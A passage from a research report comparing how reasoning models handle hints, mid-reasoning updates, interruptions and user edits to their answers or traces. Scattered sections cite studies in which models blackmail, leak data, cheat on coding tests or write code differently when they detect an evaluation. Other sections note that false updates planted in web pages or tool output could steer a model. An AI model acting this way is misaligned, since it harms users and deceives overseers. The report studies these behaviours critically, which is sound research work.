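The level 3 hint contains a mistake. When $p = 3$ and $y = C = 3$, the prime 3 divides both numbers once, but it also divides their sum, 6, only once. The increase that the hint relies on does not happen, and the inequality holds for this prime because 3 × 1 − 1 = 2. A demonstrator that followed the outline would write a false step. The hint is only a sample in the tutor's instructions, and there is no evidence that it ever entered a trace, but it shows that a hint from a well-informed source can be wrong.

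### Getting the demonstrator to follow the hint

Mahdavi and colleagues write that "a reasoning model does not take instruction from inside its own trace." In their early runs, the demonstrator reacted to a hint either by ending its reasoning at once and beginning the final answer, or by opening the next paragraph with a word such as "Wait" or "But" and returning to its own argument. In response, they changed the hint's style, its opening and the words the demonstrator could use after it.

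The tutor rewrites each hint in the demonstrator's style, using the part of the trace kept after the cut as an example. "Write down the exact inequality" might become "Let me check what being cube-free gives for a prime dividing $y+C$". The tutor is not allowed to add any mathematics when rewriting.

Every hint also opens with a statement that the reasoning is not finished. It then gives one thing to verify, perhaps on a small example, and two to five specific questions based on the errors in the last solution and the step that should come next. Level 4 hints replace the questions with an instruction to check the supplied derivation and build it into the proof. Questions probably help because the most natural way to continue from a question is to answer it, whereas a statement can easily be followed by an objection.

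Finally, the software blocks certain tokens for the first 200 tokens after the hint, or roughly 150 words. The demonstrator cannot write the marker that ends its reasoning. Nor can it write "wait", "but", "however", "alternatively", "actually", "hold", "maybe", "instead", "no", "oops" or "ah". Software can block a token by giving it a very low score just before the next token is drawn. The remaining tokens then share out its probability:

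$$P'(w) = \frac{P(w)}{1 - P(B)}$$

where $P(w)$ is the original probability of an allowed token $w$ and $P(B)$ is the total probability of the blocked ones. Suppose the demonstrator would start its next paragraph with "But" half the time, "Wait" 30% of the time and "So" 15% of the time. With the first two blocked, the probability of "So" rises to 0.15/0.2, or 75%.

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had already blocked a similar list of words throughout the trace to save tokens. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B's traces became 16% shorter and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 71.3%. On AIME 2025, they became 31% shorter and accuracy rose slightly. Accuracy fell more on some visual tasks, with one model dropping from 34.8% to 27.5% on a test of reasoning about images. Short traces with these words blocked still contained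 some self-checking, so a model can reconsider without them.

### Whose voice the hint should use

Mahdavi and colleagues report that their measures raised the uptake of hints, but they do not give uptake rates with and without the measures, and they did not test each measure separately. The best outside evidence on style comes from *Thought Branches* by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025). They gave reasoning models invented scenarios where the model might blackmail somebody or leak private information, and inserted sentences into the traces that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences barely changed how often the model went on to blackmail or leak. The researchers also sampled many continuations from the same point and kept those where the model itself had produced a sentence with the right meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases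 ended the behaviour.

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no effect on the text right after them in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences sampled at that point in the trace. Sentences that the same model had written in other traces did no better than the handwritten ones, with no effect in 27.6% of cases. This suggests that a sentence has to fit the surrounding passage as well as the model's style.

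This limits what rewriting can achieve, since a correction is useful precisely when the model would not have produced it on its own at that point. Even after the rewrite, SPLICE's hints were about six times less probable than the demonstrator's own text, as measured by the student before its training.

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, had more success inserting text as a new user message than as part of the model's own reasoning. They took failed traces by Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and added a short text such as "Wait", "turtle" or an instruction to solve the problem differently. None of these texts made much difference inside the trace compared with restarting from the cut, but they raised the success rate substantially when placed in a user message. The full method, which also learns where to cut, raised average accuracy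 from 37.1% to 55.3% over four models and six mathematics benchmarks.

However, the gain may have little to do with the instruction. The standard message was "Resolve this concisely.", which contains nothing about the problem, and even an empty user message improved the results. To add a user message, the software first has to close any open reasoning block, and the models often ran into a limit of 8,192 tokens before finishing. When Jeon and colleagues tripled the limit, the advantage disappeared for both Qwen3 models they tested. Much of the benefit probably came from getting a model to stop repeating itself and answer before it reached the limit. Neither they nor Mahdavi and colleagues compared the two placements for a hint with mathematical content.

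### The traces that SPLICE repaired

Mahdavi and colleagues ran the loop on 2,500 problems from AIME and from olympiads that ask for proofs. It produced 2,130 accepted traces. The demonstrator solved 768 of those problems without help, and the other 1,362 traces contain at least one hint. The loop therefore produced accepted traces for 79% of the 1,732 problems on which the demonstrator's first solution failed.

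Every hint also gave the demonstrator another try, so that figure doesn't measure receptiveness. A model that stalls once may succeed on a second attempt without a hint, and there was no comparison run with the same number of retries but no hints. In 238 of the accepted traces, the tutor had reached level 4 without verified progress, but the trace still ended in a correct solution.

On the remaining 370 problems, the loop ran out of calls at the highest hint level. Mahdavi and colleagues report that the demonstrator ignored or contradicted every hint on these problems, although a level 4 hint works out the step where the solution is stuck. All three measures were in place throughout. The failures resemble those in the earlier AIME experiment, and it is again unclear whether the model rejected the mathematics or could not follow it.

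### What the student learned

The student then trained by SFT on the accepted traces. The main baseline is the same student trained on the demonstrator's first, unedited trace for each of the 2,500 problems, whether or not it was correct. The tests were 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, with eight attempts at each, and 45 proof problems, with 32 attempts at each. AI judges graded the proofs from 0 to 7, using a method that agreed fairly well with human grades on a sample of 90 proofs.

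| Traces used for training | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more (of 1,440) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 unedited | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| 768 solved without help | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| 2,130 accepted by SPLICE | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| 2,009 left after removing faulty ones | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

Most of the faulty traces had grown too long, and the tutor had shortened them badly. The student trained without them scored 3.9 points higher on AIME than the student trained on unedited traces, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 6.9. Its mean proof score rose on 33 of the 45 problems and fell on 12. These gains are real but from a low base, and two-thirds of its proof attempts still scored below 1. Its mean proof score was 0.11 higher than that of the student trained only on unaided successes, but the interval just included zero.

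The student took every test without hints, one attempt at a time, so the gains show that it became better at solving problems but don't measure its receptiveness to feedback. It did pick up the form of the hints. In about 30% of its proof attempts, it wrote a similar passage, saying it had more to check and asking itself questions. Students trained without hints never did this. After such a passage, its next words became less predictable, as if it were exploring. But on the same problem, attempts with these passages scored only 0.16 points higher than attempts without them, so the passages may have contributed little to the gains.

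A student model trained on more than a thousand traces in which the reasoning usually uses a hint might also respond better to hints from outside. Mahdavi and colleagues did not test this, and the training could equally have taught the student to follow wrong hints.

### What a model loses when it cannot object

SPLICE blocks the words that models use to recover from errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts and irrelevant text into correct traces from nine open models. The models usually still reached the right answer, and expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check" were central to their recovery. Paraphrasing a trace, which kept its meaning but made such expressions rarer, lowered accuracy. The habit of doubt that protects models from false solutions may also be what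 led them to discard a correct one on AIME.

These words are an imperfect sign of an error, though. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave models the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether a word such as "wait" or "actually" appeared in the next two sentences. In the open model OLMo-3, RL made these words a more reliable sign of an error, but it also made the model use them more readily in general. Banning them would therefore suppress some needless objections along with the justified ones.

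SPLICE can risk this because the tutor has the reference solution. Most hints should be right, and if a bad one misleads the demonstrator, the tutor can reject the resulting solution and the software can cut the trace again. The block is also short and doesn't cover words like "check" and "verify", so the demonstrator can still test a hint on a small example. It can also reject the hint, as long as it engages with it first.

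A person correcting a model on an unsolved problem has no reference solution and no tutor to correct mistakes. Suppose the model in the baker's problem has correctly written 17 × 6 = 102 and the user inserts "17 × 6 is 112". With "But", "Wait", "Actually" and "No" blocked, the model would be more likely to continue with 112 − 45 = 67, and its context would already contain that calculation by the time it could correct the error.

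## New information that arrives while the model is thinking

The hints in the last section helped a model with a fixed problem. But sometimes the user needs to change the problem when the model is already minutes into solving it, because they gave a wrong figure or a requirement has changed. In that case the model has made no mistake, and it can't work out the new fact for itself, so it has to trust what the user says.

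Wu and colleagues tested how well reasoning models handle such updates. They ran each model once without interruption to get a full trace, then cut the trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. They inserted an update at the cut, inside the trace and between a pair of tags, and let the model continue. At the start of the prompt, they instructed the model to expect updates in this form and to use them.

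### Altering a problem so that the update matters

A program can only score the answers if the updated problem has a known solution. So Wu and colleagues worked backwards from benchmark problems. For each original problem $p$, GPT-5 helped to write an altered version $p'$ and an update $u$ that turns it back into the original:

$$p = p' + u, \qquad a^*(p') \ne a^*(p)$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer. The model starts on $p'$ and receives $u$ partway through.

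One MATH-500 problem is to find the greatest possible perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 8 units and a third side of whole-number length. The third side must be shorter than 16, so it is at most 15 and the answer is 31. In the altered version, the equal sides are 10 units long, the third side is a prime number, and the task is to find the least perimeter. The smallest prime is 2, so the answer is 22. The update then reverses all three changes, so the correct answer becomes 31. A model that ignores the update answers 22, and one that changes only the lengths of the equal sides answers 18, but both are scored as wrong with no distinction between them.

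The researchers reviewed every altered problem and kept more than 80% of GPT-5's versions unchanged. The finished set has 1,401 problems from MATH-500, AIME 2024 and 2025, GSM8K (school word problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems). Some of the coding updates concern a small detail. In one problem, the starter code names a function maxGoodNumbers, and the update explains that the name should be maxGoodNumber. A program with a correct algorithm still fails if it keeps the "s".

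This design nearly provides the check missing from *Feedback Friction*, because the same models also solve the original problems without interruption and with the right facts from the start.

The models may also have memorised answers from GSM8K and MATH-500, which are old and widely copied. When they received the altered problems with no update, they almost never gave the original answers, so they were evidently solving the problems as given. But the update restores the original problem, and a model might recognise it then and recall the answer. This would make models look better at using updates than they are.

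### The cost of a late update

The main results cover Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small 1.2. Accuracy dropped after an update, generally by more when the update came later, and at worst by 60%. The pattern held when the researchers cut the reasoning at the ends of paragraphs and when they grouped runs by absolute reasoning length. A late update must counteract more existing reasoning. At 90% of the trace, the context may already contain a nearly complete solution to the altered problem.

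About 80% of the errors after updates at the 30% mark involved self-doubt, where the model treats the update as unreliable. In one example, a jury awards scores from 0 to $y$ in the question, and the update corrects the range to 1 to $y$. The model rereads the question, finds the discrepancy, and goes back and forth between the two ranges. Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in coding, and it was rare in gpt-oss-20b.

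GPT-5 labelled the runs by reading the update and the text that followed it, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 50. It looked only at failed runs, so we don't know how often models expressed doubt and then succeeded. That may be common. In their experiments with altered traces, von Recum and colleagues found that doubt rose even after a correct step written by another model, and was slightly more frequent in runs that ended in the right answer. One model responded to such a step with "Wait", and then worked out why the step was right. So the 80% figure shows that doubt usually accompanies failure, but doesn't establish that doubt causes it.

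One of the published transcripts of self-doubt also appears to be printed under the wrong problem. That problem is about the corners of an octagon, but the transcript is about colouring the sides of four squares in a grid. It ends with 82, the correct answer to the grid problem.

### Messages that only ask for speed

Wu and colleagues also interrupted models without giving them new information. When they forced a model to stop thinking early on hard problems, it often kept reasoning in its answer, which became up to ten times longer than usual. They call this leakage. In coding tasks, the reasoning moved into the program's comments.

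When the message only asked the model to hurry, it sometimes stopped thinking almost at once, a behavior called panic. Gpt-oss-20b did this in about 30% of AIME runs interrupted at the 30% mark. On a lottery problem, it had already counted 115 winning draws out of 210 and only had to state the answer, 1/115. After the request for speed, it repeated the count correctly but answered 1/105. Panic lowered accuracy by up to 30%. But adding a request for speed to a message that contained an update made no significant difference.

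### Prompt guidance

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose prompt guidance, which surrounds the update with a few sentences in the model's own voice. Before the update, the model appears to note that it has received one from the user. The text after the update begins with "I have verified that the update is provided by the user", followed by a statement that the reasoning needs to change, and ends with "Here's my updated reasoning process:". The model continues from there.

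They report that guidance removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500, but their project page puts Qwen3's accuracy on GSM8K at around 95% of normal, so a small loss may remain. Guidance recovered only part of the loss on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3 stayed particularly fragile on coding.

A user can instead stop the model and start again with the corrected question. If the first attempt has used a fraction $X$ of a normal run, restarting brings the total to about $1 + X$ runs, or 1.9 for an update at 90%. In most cases, continuing with guidance took less reasoning than restarting. Gpt-oss-20b never needed more than 1.1 times its normal amount of reasoning on the coding problems, and its accuracy there hardly depended on when the update arrived. For the other models on hard problems, restarting takes more reasoning but avoids the remaining loss of accuracy.

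Guidance was not enough for the smallest models. Qwen3-1.7B lost up to 75% of its accuracy after updates, even on the easier benchmarks, where the 8B and 32B versions kept theirs. An 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also stayed below its normal score with guidance. These losses are relative to each model's own uninterrupted score, so the difficulty seems to be reconciling an update with a half-finished solution.

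It is unclear which part of the guidance is responsible for its effect. The guidance has three parts: an announcement of the update, a claim to have verified its source, and a commitment to revise the reasoning. The final phrase, "Here's my updated reasoning process:", could be enough by itself, since the most likely text to follow it is an updated reasoning process. Wu and colleagues tried one paraphrase and found no significant difference in accuracy, so the exact words don't matter much. But the paraphrase contained the same three parts, and removing them one at a time would have been more informative.

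### Inside the trace or in a user message

Wu and colleagues also tried closing the trace and presenting the update as a message from the user. The results depend on both the place and the wording:

| | Update alone | Update with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the trace** | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
| **In a user message** | In between | Not tested |

They conclude that inserting the update in the trace with guidance works better than sending it in a user message. That is true of the versions they compared, but only the trace version included guidance. Without guidance in either place, the user message works better, even though Qwen3 and Magistral often stopped following the required format after it and the researchers had to relax the scoring. Jeon and colleagues also found that short texts had more effect in a user message than in the trace. A possible explanation is that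 models have learned to treat a user's turn as coming from the user, and text in their own trace as something they wrote and may revise.

A third possibility is to put the update in several places at once. In *Asynchronous Reasoning*, Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025) have open models think and write their answer at the same time. When new information arrives, the software adds it to the question, the trace and the unfinished answer. Position signals attached to the tokens give a language model the order of its context, so the software can make the new text appear next to the question without reprocessing everything. The models need no extra training.

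To test this, Yakushev and colleagues used GPT-5 to split MATH-500 problems into two parts, with the second part adding a missing fact or correcting an error. When the second part came early, accuracy was close to what it was when the model got the whole problem at the start, but it fell as the delay grew. The drop was larger on 103 other problems that arrived in five or six parts on average. Some of the loss from long delays may have occurred because the software couldn't use information that arrived after the model had finished. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by placing each cut within a trace whose length they already knew.

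### Only true updates

Every update in the study by Wu and colleagues was true and useful, so their experiments measure receptiveness but not robustness to misleading feedback. This gap matters most for prompt guidance, because the software automatically added a statement that the update's source had been verified. Nobody had verified it, and the software would have added the same statement to a false update.

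How much harm this could do depends on the kind of update. Suppose the baker's problem gives 45 as the number of rolls sold, and the user writes partway through that it was really 40. The model can't check this, so it can only verify the source. If the message really comes from the user, the model should change its answer from 57 to 62, and doubting the update would be unhelpful. But if the user writes that 17 × 6 is 112, the model can check the claim and should reject it. The sentence about verification would be accurate in both cases, because the user sent both messages, but the model should believe only the first. Wu and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe the guidance as stating that the update is "correct", since the guidance's wording doesn't claim that.

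An application could make the sentence true by adding it only to messages that arrive through the user's own account, and never to web pages, files or tool output. Otherwise, an attacker could plant a false update in one of those sources, and the model would read, in its own voice, that the user had sent it.

The evidence is more encouraging for false insertions without such an assurance. As the last section described, the models tested by von Recum and colleagues usually recovered from invented facts and wrong steps. On logic tasks, the researchers also added "Wait" directly after their insertions to prompt doubt. This improved recovery from false facts by about one percentage point or less on average. It helped far more when the insertion was the beginning of an unrelated trace, improving recovery by 20.5 points for the earliest cuts. Prompt guidance instead encourages models to accept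 insertions, so it might weaken recovery. Researchers could easily test this by giving a model an original problem, inserting a false piece of arithmetic partway through, and comparing its accuracy with and without the guidance.

The same issue would arise in training. Wu and colleagues suggest training models on simulated interruptions, with rewards for correct answers and penalties for leakage, panic and self-doubt. If all the simulated updates were true, the penalty for self-doubt would teach a model to accept every update. The closest published work appears to be *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which trains search agents, but not mathematics or coding models, on messages that arrive partway through a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents with a similar interruption procedure.

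### Models that nobody outside can interrupt

All the models in the main study have open weights, since outsiders can't insert text into a closed model's reasoning trace. Wu and colleagues could only approximate the experiment on closed models. They switched off the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and asked it to write its thinking and its answer in separate fields of its visible reply, where they could interrupt it. Leakage, panic and self-doubt all appeared, and guidance partly reduced the self-doubt.

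The proxy performed well below GPT-5.4 mini's normal reasoning ability, and a model imitating a reasoning trace in its reply may treat interruptions differently from one reasoning as it was trained to. The proxy results are therefore weak evidence about GPT-5.4 mini and weaker evidence about larger closed models. OpenAI now offers a steering feature for the GPT-6 models that would allow a test with user messages, though the tester could not choose the exact point in the reasoning where the update takes effect.

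### Interruptions in speech

Voice assistants are an exception, because people routinely interrupt them. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four closed voice models, though on spoken replies, not reasoning traces. GPT-5.2 planned the conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the user's lines, including an interruption with new information. A speech system then read the lines in voices cloned from actors. In a listening test with 240 ratings, people preferred the cloned voice 97 times and the real one 92 times, and heard no difference in the other 51. For every model, the interruption came at a fixed delay after the assistant began to speak.

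Modi and colleagues divide the failures into three kinds. In "contextual inertia", the assistant continues as if nothing had changed, often after acknowledging the interruption. For example, when told that the user is avoiding caffeine, it acknowledges this and then recommends a caffeinated drink. In "interruption amnesia", it drops an earlier requirement, such as giving times in two time zones. In "objective displacement", it responds only to the interruption and never finishes the original request.

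Human reviewers, who didn't know which model they were judging, wrote a list of criteria for each of 200 conversations. A response passed only if it met every criterion for its conversation.

| Model | Inertia | Amnesia | Displacement | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 42 | 39 | 16 | 48.5% |
| GPT-realtime | 29 | 45 | 35 | 45.0% |
| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 73 | 53 | 16 | 26.5% |
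| Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 38 | 65 | 64 | 16.5% |

These categories do not include self-doubt. The closest is inertia, but there the assistant typically says it accepts the update and then fails to apply it. Displacement is nearly the opposite of ignoring an update, because the assistant responds to the new message and neglects everything else. The mathematics updates of Wu and colleagues could hardly reveal displacement, because each revises a single question and there is no second request to forget.

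The pass rates exaggerate how often these assistants fail in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only conversations in which an automatic classifier had already flagged a failure by one of the models.

Modi and colleagues took 48 of the conversations and delivered the same information after the assistant had finished speaking, to separate the effect of interruption from the difficulty of the task. Failures across the four models fell 40%, from 92 to 55. Part of that fall may come from how the conversations were selected, because a model that failed once by bad luck will often pass on a second try, interrupted or not. The models still failed 55 times without being interrupted, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in revising an answer at all.

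## Letting users edit the model's answer or reasoning

Most of the methods so far add a correction and leave the mistake in the context, although SPLICE removes a failed solution before adding a hint. Alternatively, users could edit the faulty text directly.

In the baker's problem, a user who replies that 17 × 6 is 102 leaves the model to find the faulty step in its old answer and replace everything that depended on 112. A user who edits the answer changes 112 to 102 and deletes the rest, and the model continues from there. In symbols:

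$$\text{message:}\quad y_1 = M(x, y_0, f_0) \qquad\qquad \text{edit:}\quad y_1 = \tilde{y}_0 \oplus M(x, \tilde{y}_0)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $M$ the model, $y_0$ its first answer, $f_0$ the message, and $\tilde{y}_0$ what remains of the first answer after the edit. The symbol $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text.

Editing also requires the user to know more. To replace 112, they have to know the correct number, whereas in a message they can write "you carried the wrong digit" and leave the multiplication to the model.

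### Continuing from a corrected answer

Choi and colleagues compared edits with messages on three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two larger ones (Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B). None is a reasoning model as this report uses the term, so the edits changed the steps shown in the visible answer.

GPT-5 mini stood in for the user. It pointed out the earliest serious error and suggested a fix. In the message condition, the model received this comment. In the edit condition, GPT-5 mini also rewrote the faulty sentence to match the comment and removed later text that depended on the original sentence.

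The tasks were hard mathematics problems, open-ended versions of MMLU-Pro and GPQA, programming problems, and ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and what they own or drink. For the puzzles, a logic program gave feedback by listing up to four wrong cells in the grid with their correct values.

The small models did better with edits than with messages on every task. By the last turn, Qwen had solved 92.2% of the logic puzzles with edits and 69.0% with messages. The advantage was smaller for the larger models. On GPQA, after four corrections, it was 11 to 24 points for the small models and 2.4 and 7.1 points for the large ones. Llama-3.1-70B did slightly better with messages on the logic puzzles when the feedback named only two cells at a time. Choi and colleagues suggest that the larger models had less room to improve and were better at following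 instructions. The second reason seems more likely on GPQA, where both large models started below 20% and ended at little more than 50% with messages.

Edits also used 79.1% fewer tokens, according to the first version of the paper, from October 2025. With messages, the model has to reread all its earlier answers and write a complete new one. By the last turn on the mathematics problems, Qwen was reading about 13,400 tokens and writing 1,500 with messages, compared with reading 1,500 and writing 190 with edits.

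### Why the edits helped

One explanation is that a model continues its own text without judging it but treats a message as somebody else's claim. In a third condition that bears on this, Choi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini edit the answer as before, but sent the edited text in a new user message and kept the whole earlier conversation in the context. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the last turn.

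| Task | Model | First answer | Comment in a message | Edited text in a message | Edit, then continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| | Gemma | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| GPQA | Qwen | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| | Gemma | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

In mathematics, most or all of the gain came from having the model continue the edited text. On GPQA, most of the gain remained when the user sent the edited text in a message instead, so it came from the text itself. For Gemma, this gave almost 25 of the 26 points.

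A likely reason is that GPT-5 mini, a much stronger model, wrote the corrected lines. When GPT-5 mini pointed out an error without saying how to fix it, the advantage of edits over messages on GPQA shrank from 23 points to 7 for Qwen and from 26 to 4 for Gemma. On AIME 2026, Qwen reached 53.3% with edits and 13.3% with messages, which also suggests that GPT-5 mini supplied some of the hard steps.

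Even the mathematics results don't show that authorship matters, because continuing from the edit both presented the text as the model's own and removed the old mistakes from the context. To separate these effects, the experiment would also have needed to send the edited text in a user message without the old conversation.

### Whether a correction spreads to later steps

The logic puzzles show what happens to each part of an answer. Suppose a grid has 20 cells, 12 of them right, and the feedback names 4 of the 8 wrong ones. If the model's next answer keeps 11 of the 12 right cells, Choi and colleagues would score it 11/12 for preserving correct work. Fixing 3 of the 4 named cells would score 3/4 for accepting feedback, and fixing 1 of the 4 unnamed wrong cells would score 1/4 for correcting other cells through reasoning, a measure of whether corrections spread.

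When feedback came as messages, the models kept more than 90% of their correct cells throughout. But they became worse at fixing the errors mentioned in the feedback, and the share of unmentioned errors they fixed eventually fell below 10%. These declines may partly explain why scores level off under ordinary feedback. With edits, the models fixed more of the unmentioned errors than with messages in every round, and more of the mentioned ones in later rounds.

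The researchers also regenerated the answers with only the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback in the context. Compared with this shorter context, the full history helped the models keep correct cells but made Gemma and Llama worse at fixing errors the feedback had not named. Copying from earlier answers could explain both effects.

The models also sometimes overwrote a corrected cell with a wrong value later in their reasoning, even though the correction was already in their own text.

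### Fifteen people editing summaries

The revised paper adds an experiment with human users. Fifteen people who had each written at least one paper in English corrected Gemma-3-27B's summaries of papers they knew well. They worked on the same material by sending messages, by making edits, and by choosing freely between the two, then rated each method from 1 to 10 on five questions.

Participants rated edits above messages on all five measures, with the largest difference on fatigue. They complained that, with messages, the model repeated mistakes they had corrected and changed parts they had already approved, so they had to reread everything. They gave the highest ratings to choosing freely between edits and messages, and several used messages to restructure a summary and edits to polish it. But with edits, a participant who didn't know how to fix a passage could not draw on the model's writing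 ability.

These ratings came from a small group who knew which method they were using, and nobody independently scored the finished summaries. But they suggest that the benefit isn't limited to mathematics or automated editors.

### Sending edited reasoning back as a new prompt

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, also let the user edit the model's step-by-step working, but the model does not continue from it. Instead, the software turns the edited working into a new prompt:

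1. It compares the old and new text to find what comes before the edit, the edit itself and what comes after.
2. It shortens the first part, marks the edit with asterisks and deletes the last part apart from any headings. It also hides the numbers outside the edit, so that the model can't simply repeat its old results.
3. Another language model, the "reprompter", rewrites what remains as a short outline.
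4. The software joins the outline to the original question and sends both in a fresh session.

Zhou and colleagues added the rewriting because, in early tests, a model tended to repeat old mistakes when the new prompt was too similar to the old one.

In one example, objects weighing 10 N and 6 N hang from a string that passes over pulleys, and the model had to find the reading of a spring scale in the string. It assumed the objects were at rest or moving at constant speed. This gave two different tensions, so it averaged them and answered 8 N. The user's edit explained that the heavier object pulls the lighter one, that both have the same acceleration, and that the net force of 4 N is shared between them according to their mass. The correct reading is 7.5 N.

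The paper says that the model then solved the problem without computational hints, but the 4 N and the rule for sharing it are a large part of the calculation. The reprompter's outline also kept the sentence about constant speed just before the user's correction, which contradicted it. The model had to resolve this conflict, and it followed the correction.

Most of the tests used Qwen-VL-Max, a model that reads images and text, without its long-thinking mode. An automated user with access to reference solutions made most of the corrections. On 200 problems the model had failed, it reached 150 correct answers within four rounds with the automated user's help, and 172 with help from students.

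On STEM20K, the researchers' own set of 20,000 science and mathematics problems, the model got 54.2% right at first. One correction raised this to 65.2% with ordinary dialogue and to 74.9% with an edit. After four rounds, dialogue reached 80.4% and editing 86.7%. With GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, corrections fixed the intended step more often with editing, by 11 to 13 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of more than 25% is a relative increase. The paper also reports that editing used 40% fewer tokens than dialogues that kept their full history.

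The clean-up may matter more than the editing. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the edit with three rounds of dialogue history, the correction rate fell by 11%. It fell by 23% when they removed the text processing and by 18% when they removed the reprompter. They did not test an ordinary message with the same clean-up, which removes the old errors and starts a fresh session, so it's unclear how much the editing itself helped.

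### Software that edits the trace

Both of these methods change working that the model shows in its answer. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) changes the reasoning trace itself:

$$r_{\le i} = \begin{cases} r_{<i} \oplus M(x, r_{<i}) & \text{if the trace needs no change} \\ \tilde{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_{<i}$ is the trace so far and $\tilde{r}$ is a revised version of it. In practice, the software adds a first-person sentence when it reaches a trigger, such as the start of the trace, its end or a word like "wait". For a user who wants an itinerary without commas, it adds "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." Adding the sentence at the start worked best, so most of the results concern instructions given before the model had made any mistake.

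On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the method raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by 3.0 to 6.7 points over a plain prompt. A second test, SEP, hides an unrelated instruction in the data the model has to process. The table shows the percentage of these instructions that the model correctly ignored.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder in the prompt | Reminder in the trace | Both |
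|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 43.4 |

The reminder worked better in the trace than in the prompt for two models, equally well for one and worse for another, which suggests that models don't simply give more weight to their own text than to the user's. Putting it in both places worked best in every case, perhaps because the reminder then appeared twice. The paper also finds that while a model reasons, its attention (the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token affects the next) goes mainly to the trace rather than the prompt. That could explain why a reminder in the trace helps even when the prompt already contains one.

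Software can also change a trace by resampling, which means cutting the trace just before an unwanted phrase and having the model write the passage again until the phrase no longer appears. An experiment compared resampling with inserting fixed sentences into the trace. It tested DeepSeek-R1 and two other models in five settings, including blackmail and cheating on programming tests. Inserting the sentences at random points, about once in every tenth of the trace, generally worked best. Resampling had little effect, apparently because the model expressed the same plan in other words.

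This seems to conflict with Macar and colleagues' finding that sentences sampled from the model had more influence than handwritten ones. But they selected sentences with a particular new meaning, such as an ethical concern, whereas resampling here only excluded certain phrases. Inserting a handwritten sentence repeatedly also gives it several chances to take effect.

### What happens when the edit is wrong

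If editing works because a model continues its own text without checking it, the model should follow a wrong edit as readily as a correct one. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested this directly, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model may follow a wrong correction and then invent a justification for it.

Many of the edits in the first study were flawed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged only 40.6% of a set of GPT-5 mini's mathematics edits appropriate. Most of the rest applied the feedback only partly or deleted too much, so they are weak evidence of how a model handles a false statement.

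The closest thing to a test is a check on the Deep Interaction reprompter. GPT-4o judged that the reprompter had misrepresented the user's edit in 79 of 617 cases. The model still made the intended correction in 55 of those 79 (70%), compared with 89% of the cases where the edit was represented faithfully. Some of the misrepresentations may have been harmless, but the model did not simply reproduce the outline.

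False text in a trace can mislead a model. In the resampling experiment, one model had learned to write code differently when it detected an evaluation. In one run, the software replaced the start of the model's doubts with a false statement that this was not an evaluation, and the model accepted it after that single edit. DeepSeek-R1 resisted more. It still refused after one edit that committed it to helping with insurance fraud, but complied after a second.

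In the experiments described earlier, reasoning models usually recovered from wrong steps inserted into their traces, but they also discarded correct solutions placed there, so they evidently judge text presented as their own at least some of the time. The models that benefited most from edits in the study by Choi and colleagues were small and had no training in long reasoning, so they may have been less likely to reconsider a step already written. Reasoning models might therefore be more likely to reject a user's edits, whether those edits are right or wrong.

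Messages carry the same risk. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the model compared two batteries using graphs of voltage against current. It correctly stated that a steeper line means a higher internal resistance, but it misread which line was steeper. The automated user then told it, falsely, that a steeper line means a lower resistance. The model adopted the false rule and reached the expected answer. A useful test would be to give a model the same wrong correction as a message and as an edit, and compare how often it follows each.

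### What editing requires

The user has to find the error and usually know what should replace it, so more skilled users get more from the method. In Deep Interaction's "expert" mode, where users could do some of the calculations themselves, the score on STEM20K after one correction was 82.4% instead of 74.9%.

Users also need to be able to see and edit the model's text. Choi and colleagues could not test closed models because most commercial providers don't let outsiders edit a response and have the model continue from it. Deep Interaction requires reasoning that the user can see, and a summary of a hidden trace may leave out the faulty step.

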